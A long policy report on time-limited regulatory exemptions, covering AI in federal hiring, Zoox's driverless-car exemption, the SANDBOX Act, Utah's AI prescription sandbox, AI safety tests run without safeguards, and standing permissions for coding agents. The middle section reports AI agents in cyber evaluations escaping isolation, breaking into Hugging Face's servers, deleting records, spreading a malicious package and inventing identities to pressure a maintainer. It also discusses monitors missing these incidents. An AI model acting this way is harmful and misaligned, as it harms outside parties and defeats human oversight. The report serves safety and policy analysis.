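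OPM's reason was that agencies had been too cautious. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that many had assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He argued that an employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while others get the benefits of faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and applicants may take another job while they wait. If agencies were avoiding harmless tools out of such caution, clearer guidance was useful.

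Under the memo's conditions, the official must examine the applicant's documents as well as the AI's summary, and base the decision on them. Kupor tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact if officials merely approve what the AI produces. The memo's model waiver wording is stricter than OMB's clause because it includes a duration and compensating controls such as audits, but agencies do not have to use it.

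Anex-Ries considered the guidance generally positive but worried about AI that assesses applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries argued that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets the job even if the AI doesn't make the decision. An official who reads the AI's summary first may look in the documents mainly for what confirms it. Testing the tool before use and monitoring it afterwards could reveal this bias, but under M-25-21 the agency no longer has to do either once it classifies the tool as not high-impact.

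OPM's approach therefore depends on officials continuing to review thoroughly, although agencies adopt these tools largely to save officials' time. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The official was speaking about AI in general, but a staff shortage would affect hiring reviews in the same way. A use that an agency had correctly classified could become high-impact because reviewers no longer had time to open the files. Kupor's model wording commits an agency to reconsider its classification if audits show that the review is not working. But M-25-21 does not require a yearly check of these classifications, so an agency that stopped auditing could keep the old classification indefinitely.

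## Time-limited waivers for driverless cars and AI trials

In July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received permission to run a commercial service in the United States for two years with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. The waivers described in the last section cover only the government's own AI, so private companies get exemptions under older product-safety laws or through newer programmes that suspend rules while a company tests an AI product. Most of these exemptions are short, but the officials who grant them often also plan to change the underlying rule. An exemption can then end on time without the company ever having to comply with the original.

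### Part 555

Cars sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. Under a regulation called Part 555, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt a manufacturer on one of four grounds. The first three are that compliance would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship, that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature, and that the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle. The fourth, which Zoox used, allows an exemption called a variance when compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

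A hardship exemption can last up to three years and any other up to two, according to the January 2025 text of the rule in FindLaw's *Termination of temporary exemptions*. A non-hardship exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA must end an exemption early if it is no longer consistent with the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or if the manufacturer obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition NHTSA to do so. A serious crash is not in itself a ground for ending an exemption, so NHTSA would have to find that the crash had made the exemption contrary to the public interest.

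A manufacturer that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption ends keeps the exemption until NHTSA decides, much as users of lead solder do in Europe. Zoox's exemption ends on 31 July 2028, so it would need to apply by 1 June. A slow decision would probably do less harm here than it did with solder, because Zoox could add no more than 2,500 cars a year during the delay if the annual cap still applied.

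### Exemptions for automated vehicles

NHTSA has granted few of these exemptions to makers of automated vehicles. Nuro received one in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, sought one for its Origin shuttle but never received it, InsideEVs reported. Zoox received the first for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. NHTSA is also considering an application from Robomart for a low-speed driverless vehicle.

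Zoox already had an exemption for demonstrations under NHTSA's separate Automated Vehicle Exemption Program. Its application for commercial use was open to public comment until 10 April 2026, and NHTSA approved it on 30 July. NHTSA left the cap at 2,500 vehicles a year, but an interim rule announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lets an exemption also cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect. Zoox could therefore convert its 105 demonstration vehicles into paid robotaxis (Axios, *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026). A company can now build a fleet under the demonstration exemption and put the same cars into commercial service later.

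The Zoox exemption lifts parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection. Under a condition of the grant, NHTSA issues "Operational Authorizations" that it can expand as the driving system matures (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox must also keep reporting data. These limits are useful because NHTSA does not have to decide at the start everything the cars may do for two years.

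The exemption process hardly examines the software that replaces the driver. NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for automated driving systems and no authority to demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. The finding of equal safety therefore concerns the vehicle, but passengers may mistake it for a judgement on how well the software drives.

### From exemption to new standard

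In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The next month, the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). NHTSA has proposed or announced updates to seven of the eight standards covered by Zoox's exemption, all except the one for window glass. It expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it completes this work.

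There is a good case for changing the standards rather than renewing exemptions every two years, because a brake pedal protects nobody in a driverless car, and that will still be true in 2028.

NHTSA is funding a three-year project to help create the first performance standards for automated driving, which would finish about a year after Zoox's exemption ends. If the hardware requirements are removed before those standards are in place, manufacturers could sell these cars without the cap or the special oversight, and no federal standard would cover how the software drives. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has promised "strong enforcement oversight" in the meantime. The agency could still order recalls, but a recall comes after someone has found a defect, often on the road.

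### The SANDBOX Act

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a company tests a product under supervision while the government suspends some of the rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create one for AI across the federal government. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive a federal rule that hindered its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would then review the request.

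Cruz told a Senate hearing that the government could grant a waiver "for two years", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. But the company could renew it four times, according to *S. 2750*, Legisletter's summary of the bill. A single waiver could therefore last ten years, and the programme would end after twelve.

Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, OSTP's director would have to presume that it had no objection. An agency's silence could therefore help create a new exemption, whereas under the renewal rule for cars, an official's silence only prolongs one that the regulator has already examined. The deadline would protect companies from waiting indefinitely, but an agency might miss it because it had too few staff or the product was hard to assess. The White House could then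 waive a safety rule without the regulator having judged the risk.

Companies would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed health or safety, caused economic damage, or involved an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The waiver would continue after such a report unless OSTP's director revoked it. Other reports would be due 40 days after launch, 30 days after the halfway point and 30 days before the end. In a two-year trial with no reportable incident, almost a year would pass between the first and second reports.

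The bill also provides for waivers to become law. Each year after 1 May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal based on the trials. Congress would consider the list under a fast procedure meant to finish within 60 legislative days. A committee that had not acted after 10 legislative days would lose control of the resolution. The list could include rules that Congress had expressly told an agency to make.

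A planned decision on the rule is better than ten years of renewals that are not tied to any wider review. But the office that ran the trials would also choose which results to put before Congress, and it would have reason to present its own programme as a success. The annual list would have no obvious place for a trial that showed a rule was working.

Cruz said the sandbox was "NOT a free pass", because participants would still be subject to consumer protection, contract and negligence law. But those laws mostly compensate people after an injury, while the rule a company wants waived may exist to prevent the injury.

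The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. It was still there in May 2026, and no other committee member had cosponsored it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the next Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz would have to reintroduce it.

### Utah's sandbox

Utah already has a sandbox of this kind for state rules. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that relaxes a rule for one company and one product. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, also requires the head of the relevant agency to agree. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

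The first term of an exemption from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can last no more than 12 months. A company that wants an extension must ask at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office has to answer before then. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an extension as a decision "rather than an automatic renewal". If the office does nothing, the exemption ends, whereas an NHTSA exemption continues when the agency is slow to decide on a renewal.

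Utah's original law allowed one 12-month extension of an agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised this to two from 6 May 2026, so the longest possible agreement grew from two years to three. The law behind the programme was also due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027, according to Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* lets the office consider what more it could learn from an extension and whether a new AI law is on the way. An extension can therefore keep a trial going until the legislature changes the rule.

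The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The office signed it in October 2025 and announced it the following January (OPEN MINDS, *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). The AI can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

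To compensate for the waived rules, Doctronic must send the office monthly reports and either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. In the first phase, a physician must also approve every renewal. In the second, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, but only if Doctronic has met its benchmarks and the office agrees.

The original agreement let Doctronic qualify for the second phase after 250 renewals in total. Utah's refill pilots each cover from about 20 to about 200 drugs, so under a combined total some drugs could have lost their review after very few renewals of their own. Utah now requires 250 renewals within each group of medications, which is an improvement, but 250 is still a small number. Even if the AI made no serious error in 250 renewals, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

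In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the trial and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, News From The States reported. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal. Since the pilot began, however, the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and State of Utah slides list other changes, including outside validation of Doctronic's data and clearer terms on liability. A working group of the board now comments on new proposals.

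Utah cannot waive federal law, which technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's AI prescription trial therefore depends on a state exemption with written conditions and an end date, and on a federal one that is only an expectation that the FDA will not enforce its rules.

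Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, but it is unclear what happened next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ gives that end date and mentions neither an extension nor a closure. The outcome of an older agreement is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the office signed an agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app for teenagers. A first term starting then would have ended by December 2025. The office's undated *ElizaChat* page describes the pilot as current but gives no end date and mentions no extension. Utah's default is strict as written, but patients and parents cannot tell from these pages whether the office applied it.

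The programme as a whole is growing. In the month Doctronic's term was due to end, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla Health's AI is now allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes beyond renewing a doctor's prescription. The conditions are also stricter. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first, and a severe adverse event immediately restores full physician review. The SANDBOX Act has no such automatic pause.

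### What the trials can test

Supporters argue that a trial produces evidence a ban cannot. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) points out that Utah can measure whether patients get refills sooner, whether they are harmed and what the service costs. It also argues that an agreement settles who is liable in advance, so a pharmacist can accept an AI renewal without risking their licence.

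About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no "robust evidence on benefits". The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect safety data first and leave most measures of benefit for later phases. That order was sensible, but it means that a decision to extend the trial after a year might have to be based on the hope of benefits rather than evidence of them.

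Critics worry most about removing the physician. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The first phase had no serious incidents, but this does not resolve the concern, because physicians could stop the AI's mistakes before they reached a patient. The cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI are better evidence. The state reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those figures support a cautious move to the second phase for common drugs. They provide little evidence about rare errors or about deliberate attempts to mislead the system, which outside testers found might succeed.

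Another objection is that a sandbox is mainly a way to get rid of rules. The SANDBOX Act has not passed and Zoox's exemption has only just begun, so neither is evidence either way. But in 2025, after signing the ElizaChat agreement, Utah passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. The office supported the law. The timing does not prove that the trial led to the law, but lawmakers can use what they learn from an exemption to add duties as well as remove them.

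## AI safety tests run without the usual safeguards

AI developers also suspend rules to learn, but the rules are their own. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know the most it can do, such as whether it could break into a well-defended computer network. The finished product has filters, called *classifiers*, that block requests for such attacks. A test with the classifiers on would show how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. The developer therefore switches them off for the test and uses the results to decide how strong the product's safeguards should be.

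Each new model needs a new test, so developers will need this exemption for as long as they build models, and an end date for the whole category would make little sense. The exemption is better treated as a variance, in which the tester removes one protection and supplies another. The usual substitute is isolation, which means running the test on computers with no route to any real target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testing without product safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

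In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and companies during safety tests run without the usual safeguards.

### Missing protections and the harm that followed

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without classifiers, the instructions built into its products, the "auto-review" system in which a second model checks risky actions, or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI relied mainly on an isolated environment with no direct internet access instead. Agents got out of this environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI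 models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. It reported three in July and later a fourth, which dated from January. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

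AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The models' developers had also allowed AISI to switch off their classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The test computers were isolated from AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to break through, so the incident provides no evidence that the isolation would hold.

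The need to measure a model's full ability justifies removing only some safeguards. A classifier that blocks attacks changes the test result, but a monitor can alert a person without affecting it. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

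Monitors can also miss the most serious incidents. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read transcripts after a test, they missed the incident with the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to the same conclusion. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with a product's usual instructions and software. A tester who worries that these would also lower the model's score can still tell the agent which real systems are off limits, since that should not affect how well it attacks the practice target.

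### How the decisions were made

AISI's exemption for internet access in its cyber tests continued after its justification no longer held. AISI already controlled network access closely in its other tests. It had judged the risk in the cyber tests acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The exemption had no end date, and it came to cover models much more capable than those it was meant for.

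OpenAI staff passed up several chances to stop the cyber tests. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to one of the tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to halt it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, nearly a week after the break-in at Hugging Face.

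Anthropic chose to run its models without product safeguards and relied on its partner's environment to contain them. Neither company knew the environment was open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which helps explain why the January incident went unnoticed until August.

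As at NASA, the organizations that wanted the test results also decided to accept the risk. Hugging Face and the other victims had no say in that decision.

### Equal safeguards for tests and products

None of the three organizations announced an end to testing without classifiers. They strengthened the substitutes instead.

| Organization | Before the incidents | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | Monitors are required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test; staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
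| Anthropic | Isolation depended on how the environment was set up | Partners must check the isolation before every test, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live |
| AISI | Cyber tests had open internet access and only general security monitoring | Staff must justify internet access; AISI is introducing live monitoring designed for the tests |

OpenAI is also defining who may stop a test and who must approve its restart. In July, the company's tests restarted before anyone understood the problem.

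In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) recommend "safeguard parity" between products and tests. Identical safeguards would defeat a capability test, because the classifiers would block what the tester wants to measure. A more practical version would require the test to be as safe for outsiders as the product is, by whatever means. OSHA applies a similar standard when it grants employers a permanent variance. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that test environments increasingly need "to be held to the same security standard" as its other systems.

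Tests may need more protection than products. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings. The tasks were also unusually hard. The set of 898 included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another without permission came from those 198. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to a model. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed, so checking the tasks would not be enough.

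### Customers who get fewer safeguards

Some customers receive a similar exemption for everyday work. Security staff have to study malware and look for weaknesses in their own networks, and a model with standard safeguards may refuse to help. OpenAI began relaxing its safeguards for vetted users in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By late November, its Daybreak programme had two levels. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Red adds authorized attacks and research into new vulnerabilities, and only organizations can apply for it.

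OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Blue to be adults with a paid account, prove their identity and use a physical security key. An organization applies through an administrator. OpenAI then considers the applicant's trustworthiness, the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant could improve security more widely. Customers may not pass the access on to others, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

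After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects before any safeguards are switched off. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Daybreak is off by default, and the user must also turn it on. OpenAI has also made one default stricter. Software that connected directly to its models without specifying a safeguard level used to get the most permissive one available to that customer, but with GPT-6.1 Terra it gets the standard safeguards.

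Approval for older models also does not automatically extend to new ones. A customer with only Blue access gets relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but standard ones on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI therefore has to decide again as its models improve, which guards against the mistake AISI made. But OpenAI can loosen the limits later. It at first did not relax safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users, but now does if their organization has Red approval.

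The controls are weakest after approval. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak set no end date for a customer's access and describe no regular review or procedure for withdrawing it. OpenAI can still tighten the conditions, and it gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its new account-security rules or lose access. Those rules did not require users to show that they still needed the exemption. A company that qualified because of its security team could dismiss the team or change its business, and the published terms would not require OpenAI to review its access. One exemption does have a firm end date. GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its programming interface on 1 February 2027.

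Anthropic also gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive work. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards. In its August post, Anthropic promised security practices for the Mythos 5 partners, but it did not say who qualifies, how often it reviews partners or how it would withdraw their access.

### The dispute over normalization of deviance

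Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the Challenger disaster, and two papers from 2026 differ on whether it applies to AI companies. Barkett and colleagues argue that it already does. They identify four causes, all of which they see in AI development: commercial pressure to treat safety work as an obstacle, a belief that past success proves a system safe, internal divisions that keep warnings from the people in charge, and weak outside oversight. They cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

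Lemieux and Abouzeid, who examined 18 incidents, are more cautious than Barkett and colleagues. They agree that OpenAI failed to act on early warnings and that all three organizations tested models without product safeguards. But they consider normalization of deviance only a hypothesis, because "one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance". Barkett and colleagues partly share this caution, conceding that their evidence is also consistent with companies "learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

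The incidents alone favor Lemieux and Abouzeid's argument. People have to notice a danger before they can normalize it, and Anthropic did not notice its incidents for up to seven months. OpenAI comes closer to normalizing danger, because it continued or resumed testing after three warnings in about six weeks. However, the leaders who handled the third warning did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and their staff tried to fix the fault rather than accept it. AISI's outdated judgement about internet access is the closest example of normalization, though its report does not establish that nobody revisited the judgement because a run of tests had been uneventful.

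Another possible sign comes from how Anthropic trains its models. Its automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could pass by cheating or that were otherwise flawed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use for longer. If reviewers expected false alarms because nothing bad had followed earlier flags, this would resemble the O-ring reviews. But they may simply have made mistakes under a heavy workload, since Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them.

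Better records could settle the question. The Rogers Commission could follow the O-ring decisions from flight to flight because NASA had documented its reviews. The equivalent for AI would be a log of every test run without the usual safeguards, including the uneventful ones. It would need to show who approved each test and why, what protections replaced the usual ones, and how staff responded to any warning. The log would support Barkett and colleagues if it showed that staff approved tests of stronger models mainly because earlier tests had gone well, and treated each anomaly as a reason to tolerate the next, but it would count against their argument if staff had tightened the conditions after each warning.

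Barkett and colleagues also propose comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies, which outsiders can already do. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. This evidence would be useful but indirect, because a published policy may leave out the rules for internal tests, and a company can have a good reason to relax a rule just after a rival releases a model.

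An outside investigation could reveal more about how people made these decisions. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR may question employees, who are free to share confidential information, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The transcripts record what the models did, but to learn why people kept approving the tests, METR would also need to see the approvals and the discussions that led to them.

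## Standing permissions given to AI agents

Developers decide when to test their models without the usual safeguards, but users of AI agents also grant exemptions, often by pressing a key. A programmer who is tired of approving the same command can approve it for future uses, and that permission usually has no end date. Many users turn off approval requests altogether.

### How a permission check works

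The model inside an AI agent only proposes actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The software around the model decides whether to carry them out. Claude Code first compares each proposal with the user's saved rules, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. In manual mode, if no rule applies and the action could change something, the software shows the user the proposal and waits for an answer. It runs most read-only commands without approval.

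In an example from Anthropic's instructions, Claude needs approval to run a project's tests. The user can approve that one run, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option saves a rule for the whole project that lets Claude run the test command, with any settings added to it, without asking again.

Such a permission can cover more than the user had in mind. Claude Code offers it only when the request can show everything the new rule would allow, but users see the text of a command rather than all its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that mishandled files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A saved approval also covers code added to the script later. The rule names a command and not a model, so it stays in force when the user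 switches to a more capable model. Similarly, AISI's decision to allow internet access in its cyber tests outlasted the weaker models it was meant for.

### Which permissions expire

Some permissions expire at the end of a session, which is one continuous piece of work with the agent. The table compares Claude Code with two other products, based on Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*.

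| Product | Ends with the session | Lasts until someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission to edit files | Permission to run a command or fetch pages from a website, within one project |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Commands and websites allowed "in this Session" | Commands, websites, files and folders the user chooses to "Always Allow" |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Tools allowed for the rest of the session | Tools allowed for one project, and websites allowed for every project |

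OpenAI's Codex also saves the commands that a user adds to its list of allowed commands, so that later runs can skip the request.

A session can last longer than users expect. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that closing the window does not withdraw a session permission, which can still apply when the user resumes the session.

Neither Microsoft nor GitHub describes a way to give a saved permission an end date. Users have to remove permissions themselves, using a command that each company provides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 systems that researchers had proposed or built, and found that the commercial agents let users change permissions over time, which the research systems mostly did not address. But a user who no longer sees any requests has little reason to open the list of saved permissions,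 so most saved permissions probably remain in effect by default.

### How often people give up the check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people used full automatic approval in Claude Code more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

More recently, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. At some point, 62% of users had used "bypass" mode, which skips the requests, or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, although Anthropic advises using it only on isolated systems where Claude can't do damage. The session figure does not continue the earlier trend, because starting a session in bypass mode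 is a different measure from full automatic approval.

Users also write permission rules by hand. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect.

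### Justified trust or fatigue

In its February study, Anthropic argued that experienced users were still overseeing Claude, but in a different way. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Experienced users may have learned which actions were safe, let Claude carry them out, and stepped in when something went wrong.

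The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they first appear. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so part of the increase in interruptions may only replace refusals. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were watching the agent, but not necessarily for danger. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, so people may find it harder to supervise agents this way in law or medicine.

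The other explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. The 97% approval rate is not enough to show this, because most requests were probably for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But they may reject plans as a matter of taste, so the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully they check for danger.

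An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People may be more careful at work than the testers were, because the testers were not risking their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and others who saw it late. Even so, fatigue explains the decline better than justified trust does, because the commands were just as dangerous late in a session as early in it.

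*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It found that how closely people checked an agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The paper therefore advises companies not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. With a "don't ask again" option, however, a user in a hurry can turn one careless approval into a permanent rule.

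*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests per session. The study collected only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Trust and fatigue can both influence the same person. A programmer who has stopped reading permission requests may be right to switch them off and check the finished work instead. Checking afterwards works for mistakes the programmer can undo, but not for a deleted database or an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

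### Other ways to approve actions

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This check makes auto mode closer to a variance, whereas bypass mode works as a waiver because it puts nothing in place of the user's approval.

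In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

Auto mode is less effective at blocking actions that an agent takes to finish a task but that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real actions of this kind, in which the reviewing model let 17% through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

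Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest saved rules, since they would let commands skip the review. But it does not delete them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user could therefore restore a permission from months earlier without deciding to grant it again.

Users can also write their rules in advance, before they are tired or busy. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and planning a trip. One group approved or refused every action, another let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third set standing rules at the start.

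Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results says that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked. The study took about 15 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to be the full explanation. Some participants may not have recognized that an action went too far.

### Emergency access to patient records

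Hospitals had a similar problem with exceptions long before AI agents. Employees' roles usually determine which patient records they can open on a hospital's computer system. But care is unpredictable, and a doctor may urgently need a record that their role does not let them open. Røstad explains in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* that clinicians must be able to bypass the controls in such situations, because access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Hospitals therefore let clinicians override the controls, but are supposed to limit and audit these overrides.

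*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The written rule still limited access by role, but the limits were looser in practice.

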